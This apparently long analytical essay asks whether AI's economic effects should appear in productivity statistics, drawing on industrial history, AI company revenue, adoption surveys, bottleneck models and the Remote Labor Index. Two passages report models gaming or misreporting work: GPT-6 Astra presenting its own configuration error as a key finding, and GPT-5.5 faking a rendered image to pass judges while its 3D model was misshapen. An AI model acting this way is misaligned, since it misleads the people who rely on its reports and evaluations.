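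As with electricity, the history supports each side on a different point. A transformation can be under way while national growth looks ordinary, so the visibility premise does not always hold. But this transformation took generations, as the skeptics expect, and even at the end of it British growth was slow by the standards of this debate. Output grew by 0.7 percent a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 2.4 percent a year between 1830 and 1856. The growth rate rose by a factor of about three and a half over roughly a century, whereas Cotra's definition requires a factor of ten. An economy heading for 30 percent growth within a decade would look normal for a much shorter time.

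Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses an earlier period to argue that power can shift before output does. By 1700, European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 it was already too late for the rest of the world to do much about European dominance. He suggests that AI could likewise cause an irreversible change before growth accelerates.

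Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, which is far from perfect, and other historical cases might fit AI better. One could also argue that the internet and the big technology companies were already the equivalent of the sailing ships. He concludes only that such a sequence would not be totally inconsistent with history. That is a reasonable use of the example, but it has little bearing on when AI will raise growth. It matters more to people who worry about who will control AI, and they should not rely on GDP as a warning sign.

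Most obviously, AI is spreading faster than the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, so its effects may not stay hidden in aggregate productivity statistics for as long. Steam took about sixty years after Watt's patent to catch up with water power, while more than half of European workers were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's launch. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the AI figure counts even the lightest users, while the steam figure measures the engines' capacity in horsepower. But AI is software, so a company can start using a better model without building a new mill. Crafts also notes that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the rapid and sustained improvement in computer chips.

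Early industrial machinery transformed a few industries and left most services almost untouched, whereas AI is most useful in services such as finance, information and professional work, which are a large part of a modern economy. If industries that produced a quarter of national output became 10 percent more productive, national productivity would rise by 2.5 percent, which would be hard to miss if it happened within two or three years. The premise that gains would show up in national figures is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for cotton, but only once firms rely on AI for much of their work. Physical work may still hold back national productivity growth, as farming and domestic service did in Britain.

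An observer in 1800 could also have looked at trade figures. These would have shown, as GDP figures would not, that cotton machinery would matter far more than the hot-air balloon, which the Montgolfier brothers had invented in 1783. Cotton goods grew from 6 percent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 percent twenty years later, according to Spartacus Educational, while growth in the whole economy still looked unremarkable.

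## Revenue, usage and adoption as other measures

For AI, the closest equivalent of cotton exports is AI companies' revenue from customers. Some forecasters prefer to track this revenue instead of productivity. Companies know their sales within weeks, whereas official productivity figures come out quarterly and can be revised long afterward. Sales are also hard to fake because customers have to pay, and the amount they will pay may be better evidence than an executive's guess in a survey. A firm that reports no benefit from AI but keeps renewing a $100,000 contract has probably found some use for it.

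But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, not what they produce with it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If usage fees were $5 billion over 28 days and subscription fees were $1.3 billion over a month, annualized revenue would be about $81 billion.

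Anthropic gave the same figure for the end of October 2026, shortly before it listed its shares. The table also lists earlier figures from Anthropic's announcements, which Willison (2026) collected, and from InterCapital, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

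| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | InterCapital |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | InterCapital |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Willison |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | Willison |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Willison |
| August 2026 | Over $65 billion | Axios |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | Ehsan |
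| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | Ehsan |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its annualized revenue figures, and the company warns that they can swing with holidays. But they are fairly close to the revenue in its ordinary accounts, which was $16.96 billion from July to September, or about $68 billion a year. In mid-August, the midpoint of that quarter, the reported annualized figure was just over $65 billion.

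OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine because published figures differ. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target. In late September, however, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

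The figures of $40 billion and $50 billion are compatible, because the first is an average over a quarter in which revenue was rising quickly. The $70 billion figure is much harder to reconcile with them. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, so a generous projection could raise the figure a lot.

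OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $131 billion a year, using the lower figure for OpenAI. Anthropic accounts for most of the recent growth, and even its growth is slowing. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47 percent between the second and third, when it was still about twelve times as high as a year earlier. Anthropic expects growth in its annualized revenue to slow further, possibly by a lot.

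### Any use and heavy use

Total revenue doesn't show how many firms pay for AI or how much each relies on it. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent did at the end of 2025. According to Gowder, more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. In a separate survey of individuals, 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025.

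These rates are lower than the 69 percent of firms that used AI in the four-country survey of executives. The surveys define AI differently, but the mix of firms they count also matters. In an economy of 90 firms with five employees each and ten firms with 500, if all the large firms used AI and none of the small ones did, only 10 percent of firms would use it, but 92 percent of employees would work for a firm that did. A survey that gives every firm equal weight would therefore report far less adoption than one that mostly reaches large firms.

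None of these rates measures heavy use, for which Anthropic's large accounts are a better guide. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Even if all were American, they would be only about 0.2 percent of the roughly six million US firms with employees.

Revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. The Census adoption rate rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, and Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold over the following year. Some of that growth came at the expense of rivals, but adoption can't have risen nearly enough to explain the rest, so existing users must be spending far more. Most American firms still use AI very little, but Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's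 output.

Surveys of typical firms are therefore poor at detecting what the heaviest users gain from AI. Those users may be atypical in other ways too. Businesses provide about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to InterCapital, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company depends heavily on programming and that its revenue base would narrow if spending on coding tools leveled off. Some of that spending probably pays for code still waiting for human review, which Chen and Stratton found limits the gains from coding tools.

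### Why revenue can soar while productivity stays flat

The simplest explanation is that AI revenue is still tiny compared with the economy. The two companies' $131 billion is 0.4 percent of American output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. It is 0.2 percent of world labor income, which is roughly $60 trillion a year, or about half of world output.

How long AI revenue would take to become large relative to the economy depends on how often it doubles. In October, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $10 billion while OpenAI's hardly changed, so their combined revenue grew by about 8 percent. At that pace, it would double every nine months. The table compares this with doubling every two years, assuming the economy stays the same size.

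| AI revenue equal to | Amount | Doublings needed | Years, doubling every nine months | Years, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of US output | $0.32 trillion | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10% of US output | $3.2 trillion | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| 10% of world labor income | $6 trillion | 5.5 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| All world labor income | $60 trillion | 8.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

AI could transform the economy without reaching the last row, because it would probably be much cheaper than the people it replaced. If AI did half the world's work at a tenth of the present cost, it would earn $3 trillion, which is only four and a half doublings away.

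The AI companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, while the United States produced about $8 trillion. If half the revenue came from American customers, those customers spent about 0.17 percent of national output on AI. If each dollar they spent produced three dollars' worth of output, AI would have raised national output by about 0.5 percent. Even if the whole gain had come in one year, it would be smaller than the 0.8-point fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025.

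So the AI industry can grow very fast while productivity stays flat for now, much as cotton mills boomed in the 1780s while the British economy grew slowly. But this explanation will not hold for long if AI spending keeps growing at this rate. After four more doublings, which would take three years at October's pace, American customers would be spending almost 3 percent of national output on AI, and the same assumptions would imply a gain of about 8 percent. If measured productivity still showed no gain by then, the most likely explanations would be that customers were getting much less than three dollars of output per dollar spent, or that they were getting it in forms the accounts don't capture.

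### Whether long timelines require a sharp slowdown

Skeptics of short AI timelines used to object that these forecasts rested on intuition or on loose analogies, such as comparing the computing power needed to train an AI with that of a human brain. They thought a cautious person should wait for solid trends. In 2026, some people who expect advanced AI fairly soon began to reply that solid trends now exist, and that cautious people should take them seriously even if the result sounds radical.

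Revenue is the trend that depends least on theory. Tests of AI's abilities use tidy, well-defined tasks that may not resemble real jobs, whereas revenue comes from actual purchases. Revenue is also harder to dismiss as hype than a company's valuation, which reflects investors' bets on the future. People who use AI every day and keep paying for it are less likely to be wrong about whether it helps them. If revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, AI will be a large part of the economy within a decade. Very long timelines therefore require growth to slow dramatically, and on this argument anyone who predicts such a slowdown has to justify it.

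The arithmetic supports the first half of this. Even if AI revenue doubled only every two years, it would reach a tenth of American output in about nine years. Someone who thinks transformative AI is fifty years away, and that AI will remain a minor industry until then, has to expect revenue growth to slow much more than that.

Revenue growth is certain to slow sharply at some point, but we can't tell when from how fast it has been. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 930-fold between January 2024 and October 2026. If it did so again, which nobody seriously expects, the company would be taking in about $75 trillion a year by the middle of 2029, more than all the world's workers earn today.

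The slowdown would not have to be unusual either. At October's pace, the two companies' combined revenue would grow by about 160 percent in a year. If it does, and the growth rate then halves every year, to 80 percent, 40 percent, 20 percent and so on, revenue would level off at about $1.25 trillion. That would make AI one of the world's largest industries, but it would be only about 2 percent of world labor income. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, and OpenAI's revenue has already been flat for two months.

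Anthropic has so far been an exception to this pattern, growing twelvefold in a year that it started with billions of dollars in annualized revenue. This growth makes it hard to argue that AI is a fad few people will pay for. It is much weaker evidence that AI will replace most workers, because assistants that made every programmer and analyst somewhat faster could also earn a trillion dollars a year. To choose between these outcomes, a forecaster needs a view on why revenue is growing and whether that cause will persist.

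### Turning revenue into a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, tries to supply such a cause by linking revenue to what the models can do. It wants to predict when AI will fully automate coding, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The group measures capability with an index that combines many tests into one score. It then fits an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which can be written as:

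future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The last step is to guess the leading developer's annual revenue when AI fully automates coding. Suppose the guess is $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about twelvefold from $81 billion, which corresponds to a gain of about 16 points on the index. The group estimates that the index is rising by 15 points a year, so coding would be fully automated in about 13 months.

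The advantage of forecasting with the index, rather than extending revenue over time, is that the forecast need not assume capability will keep rising at a steady rate. The forecast moves later if companies build fewer data centers, because the index should then rise more slowly, and earlier if AI speeds up AI research.

At this rate of growth, the guess about final revenue hardly affects the date, even though it looks like the weakest step. Had the guess been $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the date would be only a year later. The assumed growth rate matters far more. The forecasters themselves expect growth to slow soon, and their median estimates of the current rate range from fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 1.4 years and $10 trillion in 2.7 years. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take 3.6 years to reach $1 trillion and almost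 seven to reach $10 trillion.

The fitted curve is also less informative than it looks. Revenue and the index have both risen steeply for a few years, and any two quantities that rise this way will fit together well, whether or not one causes the other. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power goes to customers rather than research. The forecasters acknowledge both problems and adjust their estimates by judgment. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn even though it had released a new model, which is another reason for caution. Forlini attributes the stall partly to the model's poor reception, and rivals were also taking business.

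The group gives revenue less weight than its preferred method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo gains some confidence because these two methods and a third, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave him nearly the same date. But all three feed into the same model, and the same person chose the inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. The date is also a forecast of when AI companies will automate coding, which could happen well before or well after AI changes the wider economy.

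### What pushes revenue above or below AI's real value

Losses are a common reason to distrust AI revenue. If companies sell AI below cost, customers may buy much more than they would at full price. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter, according to Landymore. Its revenue was $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue, and it had made an operating profit the quarter before.

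Much of this spending pays for research on future models, so the losses overstate any subsidy to current customers. Accounting charges can make headline losses even more misleading, and they made up $34 billion of the $42 billion Anthropic lost in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Still, selling below the cost of serving customers biases revenue upward as a measure of what AI adds to the economy. A customer who pays $1 for an answer that costs $2 to produce may value it at only $1.50, and the sale then destroys 50 cents of value. Anthropic may also find it hard to stop selling cheaply if demand is weaker than expected, since it has committed to $518 billion of computing power that it largely can't cancel.

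Purchases within the AI industry also bias revenue upward, but how much depends on whose revenue one counts. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of their investment returns to them as cloud sales, as Ehsan points out. This inflates the cloud companies' revenue, not Anthropic's. Chip sales are even further from the final customer. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-center products in a single quarter. That is almost three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the third quarter. Adding chips, cloud services and models together would count the same dollar several times, and much of the total would be spending on AI that nobody has used yet. The AI Futures Project sensibly leaves Nvidia out. But Anthropic's sales can be inflated in the same way when its customers are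 AI startups spending their investors' money.

Trials also bias revenue upward. A company that is testing five coding tools pays for all five, even if it will keep only one. Annualizing makes this worse because it multiplies a single busy month by twelve. But most AI companies charge for usage, so a customer who gives up on a tool soon stops paying for it. Trials can inflate revenue for some months, but they can't sustain it for years unless new customers keep replacing the disappointed ones.

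Competition has the opposite effect, because falling prices let usage grow without revenue growing. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If prices fell as fast as costs, a company with flat revenue would be delivering about 20 percent more work after two months and three times as much after a year. OpenAI's usage may therefore have grown in the autumn even though its revenue was flat. Free models also push prices down, although fewer than 6 percent of the American businesses in one dataset used the platforms associated with them. New models from Google and Amazon add to the competition, and the $131 billion doesn't include their sales.

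Revenue also leaves out free chatbots and, more importantly for forecasts, the AI that companies use in their own research. Productivity statistics have the same gap.

Even an accurate revenue figure would not show whether customers were buying assistance or full automation. If an accounting firm spent $100,000 on AI, the AI company would record the same revenue whether the tools helped the firm's accountants or replaced them.

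## Assisting with tasks and replacing whole jobs

People who expect transformative AI soon often reject the precursor premise on the grounds that assisting with a job is different from fully automating it. If most of AI's value comes from mastering the last task in a job, very valuable AI might arrive only just before transformative AI, and small gains today wouldn't be evidence that transformative AI is far off.

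### How much faster AI can make a job

Suppose a tax return takes an accountant 10 hours, and AI speeds up a share f of that work by a factor of s. The rest of the work, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the part that AI speeds up shrinks from f to f/s. The new time is therefore (1 − f) + f/s of the old time, and the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

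| Share of the work AI speeds up (f) | Factor (s) | Hours per return | Overall speed-up (S) | Speed-up if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, AI does 99 percent of the work a hundred times as fast, but the 1 percent it can't help with takes up half of the remaining 12 minutes.

At f = 1, the work takes none of the accountant's time. A firm with 20 accountants and AI that speeds up 99 percent of the work can prepare 50 times as many returns as before. To double that output, it needs 20 more accountants or better AI. With full automation, it needs only more computing power, which it may be able to rent the same day, whereas an accountant takes years to train. If this happened in enough jobs, the extra output could pay for more computers, which would produce still more output.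 This feedback loop is why some economic models predict explosive growth from full automation but not from assistance.

But the jump may not be large. If an accountant charges $1,000 for a tax return and the computing needed to prepare it costs $900, full automation saves only 10 percent.

The formula also supports the reply less than one might expect. AI that does 90 percent of a job ten times as fast makes the worker about five times as productive, and an economy full of such workers would show measurable gains. In the European Central Bank's survey, the reported time savings came to about 3.8 percent of all hours, which is what the formula gives if AI doubles the speed of only about 8 percent of all work.

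### Errors and the time spent checking

Errors are one reason that AI can do most of a job and still save little time. If AI does each step of a 100-step job correctly 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes the job correctly only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If errors were ten times rarer, at 99.9 percent accuracy per step, it would succeed 90 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI never catches its own.

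The time people spend checking AI's work matters just as much. Suppose AI prepares a whole tax return in 100 steps, an accountant needs 3 hours to check it, and redoing a return that contains any mistake takes the full 10 hours.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | What the accountant does | Average hours per return | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Checks every return | 9.3 | 1.1 |
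| 99.9% | 90% | Checks every return | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 99.99% | 99% | Checks every return | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 99.99% | 99% | Redoes only returns that turn out to be wrong | 0.1 | 100 |

The biggest gain comes in the last row, where the AI is no better than in the row above but the firm has stopped checking its work. Whether a firm stops checking depends on how much a mistake costs and who is liable for it, as well as on the model. The gain could therefore come some time after the AI that makes it possible, or never in work where the law requires a human signature.

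*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count that as failing, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. Some mistakes are hard to spot. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' responses too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

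Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch has partly automated that task. Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact as other tasks reach the same point. None had by November, when Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer and older models all fell short of the standard for employees, though Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent. AI can evidently improve a lot at a set of tasks before anyone can hand one over to it.

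### Bottlenecks across the economy

The speed-up formula assumes that a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. An economy is more flexible, because when AI makes one thing cheap, people can buy more of it and less of something else. Economists often represent this with a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use this one:

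Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and ωᵢ is that task's initial share of spending. The elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task's price falls by 1 percent relative to another's, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, a bottleneck task takes up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

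If AI speeds up a share f of all work by a factor of s, and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, this function gives:

S = [(1 − f) + f · s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, this reduces to the speed-up formula. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, although published estimates range from below one to above one.

| f | s | S if σ = 0 | S if σ = 0.5 | Infinitely fast AI, σ = 0 | Infinitely fast AI, σ = 0.5 |
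|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 84 | 100 | 10,000 |

The elasticity hardly matters when AI speeds up work moderately. But if AI became almost infinitely fast at 90 percent of the work, output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold depending on the elasticity, which economists have not estimated precisely. The gain also depends on whether workers move to the remaining tasks. If none did, an elasticity of 0.5 would give the same results as the original formula. Such moves can be slow, since a programmer needs time to train as an electrician.

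Ramani and Wang, in The Gradient, imagine an economy with two activities, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings, where writing 100 times faster might only double output. The original formula gives the same result if each activity is half of the economy. If an activity makes up 2 percent of the economy, even speeding it up infinitely would raise output by only about 2 percent.

Bottlenecks can also involve quality rather than quantity. The economist Michael Kremer formalized this idea in 1993 in the O-ring model. As *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts, the name comes from the defective seal involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. If a product takes ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.5, it has about 0.1 percent of its full value (0.5^10). Perfecting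 one task doubles this to 0.2 percent. Perfecting each remaining task doubles the value again, and the last one raises it from 50 to 100 percent. Steady growth in percentage terms can therefore look like a sudden jump in dollars.

### How much bottlenecks slow growth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links". For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links.

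Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. Their estimate is around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. They find that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same kinds of tasks. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. These figures are preliminary. A February draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put a similar gap at 5 points or more.

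Their projections are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable sometime after 2100. But the results depend heavily on how fast AI automates tasks. In the fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

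The Anthropic Institute published scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues that run only to 2030. The economists attach no probabilities to them. American GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario, and 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15 percent a year.

The extreme scenario undermines a simple version of the last-task argument. Growth reaches 15 percent when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and none of the physical work, with an elasticity of 0.5. In this model, bottlenecks limit the gains but don't postpone them until AI can do everything. The speed at which AI takes over tasks matters more. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a similar result from Davidson and colleagues, whose model allows explosive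 growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues therefore think that AI's muted effects on the labor market so far fit either a modest scenario or the very beginning of an extreme one. If they are right, we can't yet use the skeptics' null result to tell which.

### The Remote Labor Index

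Productivity figures are little help in judging how close AI is to fully automating a job, so some researchers test this directly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly from people who had done the work for clients on the freelancing site Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video editing and data analysis. They took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and about $630.

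An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. There is no partial credit, so the index measures whether AI can replace the professional on a project rather than how much it can assist.

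In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent at the time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 21.3 percent for the best of the other models in the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

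The rise from 18 to 41 percent between consecutive versions may exaggerate the jump, because a score that starts near zero and ends near 100 percent tends to rise fastest in the middle even if the underlying improvement is steady. Counting successes per 100 failures is one way to correct for this. That number rose from about 2.6 in October 2025 to 19 in July and 70 in November. It doubled roughly every three months at first and then roughly every two, so progress was already very fast and then sped up.

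The testing conditions also changed. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticize its work, with a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise since October 2025 therefore comes from better use of the models. The gain is still real, since a business could use the same methods, but the curve is harder to read as a measure of the models alone.

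The July results conflict with the simple reliability arithmetic. If small errors accumulated over many steps, AI should fail more often on projects that take people longer. Instead, its success rate was flat or rose slightly with project length. It finished some long coding and digital art projects within minutes but couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps an AI takes, and agents can correct some of their own mistakes. But the failures seem to depend more on the kind of work than on its length, so cutting the error rate per step may not be enough to automate the projects AI still fails.

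### Why the higher scores have not raised output

One reason is that the latest official productivity figures end in September, and the 41.3 percent result came out in November. Even up-to-date figures would be unlikely to show a large effect yet, because a client can't tell in advance which projects the AI will get right.

Suppose a client spends 2 hours checking the AI's work on a median project and pays a freelancer to do the full 11.5 hours whenever the AI fails. At the October 2025 success rate of 2.5 percent, each project takes 13.2 hours of human work on average, which is longer than without AI. At the July 2026 rate of 15.8 percent, it takes 11.7 hours, still slightly longer. At the November model's rate of 41.3 percent, it takes 8.8 hours, a saving of about a quarter. On these assumptions, AI saved no time until the November model, even though its success rate had already risen sixfold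 by July.

This is a small-scale example of the pattern that the reply to the precursor premise predicts. The pattern depends on checking being expensive, and so far people have had trouble automating it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models, but it accepted far too many projects from two newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human judges, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice that the actual 3D model was misshapen.

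Cost is another obstacle. If an AI agent used a full $150 budget on every median project and succeeded 41.3 percent of the time, the client would spend about $363 on AI for each success, compared with $200 for a freelancer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Some projects would need much less than $150, and prices are falling, so cost may delay widespread use more than prevent it.

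The projects also differ from ordinary jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with people, and made sure each brief and its files contained everything needed. In most jobs, finding out what the client wants and which files matter is part of the work. Success on 41 percent of these projects doesn't mean AI could replace 41 percent of remote workers.

### Whether many jumps would add up to a smooth curve

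Even if each job's output jumps when AI masters its last task, the whole economy's output may not jump. AI will probably master some jobs, such as data entry, long before others, such as trial law. Each jump would be small compared with the economy, and hundreds of them spread over decades would look like ordinary growth. So Christiano's expectation of gradual change could be right for the economy even if it is wrong for any particular job.

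The effect on growth depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over one job after another. Suppose AI eventually takes over jobs that employ 40 percent of workers, and the displaced workers all find equally productive work elsewhere. If this takes 20 years, AI frees 2 percent of workers a year and adds roughly 2 percentage points to annual growth, which would be historic but not explosive. If it takes two years, AI frees 20 percent of workers a year, and annual growth could rise by 20 points or more. In practice it would rise by less, because so many people could not change jobs that fast.

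The jumps would come close together if the same missing ability kept AI from taking over most jobs. Learning on the job is the obvious candidate, since Patel thinks its absence keeps AI out of most office work. A company that solved this problem could make AI suitable for thousands of occupations at once. The jumps will be spread out if each occupation instead needs its own fix, such as better handling of 3D software for architects or permission to file documents for lawyers.

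Recent results are mixed on how broadly AI is improving. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, scores in Anthropic's table rose sharply on tests that seem to have little in common. They rose from 31 to 51 percent on business workflows, from 45 to 73 percent on reading charts, and from 28 to 65 percent on controlling simulated robots. This suggests that some improvements carry over widely. But scores on another test of knowledge work rose only from 61.5 to 66.1 percent, and at Epoch only chart-making has crossed the threshold so far. Kan and colleagues observe that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and expect it to become more so.

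The precursor premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. AI will probably take over the easier office jobs first, but perhaps only a year or two before the rest. The easier jobs may also be too small a part of the economy for automating them to noticeably raise national productivity.

### Physical work and the bottlenecks that remain

The bottlenecks that people use to explain away today's small gains could also limit later ones. If a few tasks that AI can't do can hold back a job now, a few jobs that AI can't do may hold back the economy later. Someone still has to build houses, repair pipes and care for patients, and an article in The Gradient argues that growth is unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in the physical world.

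Suppose 60 percent of all work is cognitive, and AI takes over all of it at almost no cost. If the economy needs cognitive and physical work in fixed proportions, and all the displaced workers move into physical jobs, output rises 2.5-fold and then grows only as fast as physical work allows. Output would grow about 30 percent a year if this transition took three and a half years, enough to meet Open Philanthropy's growth-based definition of transformative AI, but less than 5 percent a year if it took 20 years. So growth could be extraordinary for a short time despite physical bottlenecks, but it would not last unless AI removed them too.

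Better AI could control robots and help design them, and some of the relevant skills are improving quickly, as the rise from 28 to 65 percent on the simulated robotics test shows. But real robots need motors, batteries and factories, and can't be copied for free as simulated ones can. Similar bottlenecks may slow AI research, which needs experiments as well as ideas.

A forecaster can consistently expect small gains now and explosive growth soon, but needs a reason to think that today's bottlenecks, and the ones that come after them, will be overcome quickly. Saying that AI is only assisting people so far doesn't provide that reason, because it would explain the null result equally well if AI kept only assisting people for the next 30 years.

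### Telling a coming jump from a plateau

The time people spend checking AI's work is a better guide than national productivity to whether a jump is coming or AI has reached a plateau. National productivity could look flat in both cases until the jump arrives. If a jump is coming, we would expect firms to accept more of AI's work without changes and spend less time reviewing each piece. If AI has reached a plateau, it may keep producing more work while the time spent reviewing it grows just as fast, as Chen and Stratton found at software firms.

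The kinds of tasks AI fails at also matter. If each new model succeeds at some tasks the last one failed at, such as transcribing music, fewer will remain. But full automation may be far off, even as average scores rise, if several generations of models fail at the same tasks. A field can seem close to full automation for a long time. Ramani and Wang cite a review of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. They also note that radiology job postings hit a record high in 2021, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had advised hospitals to stop training radiologists.

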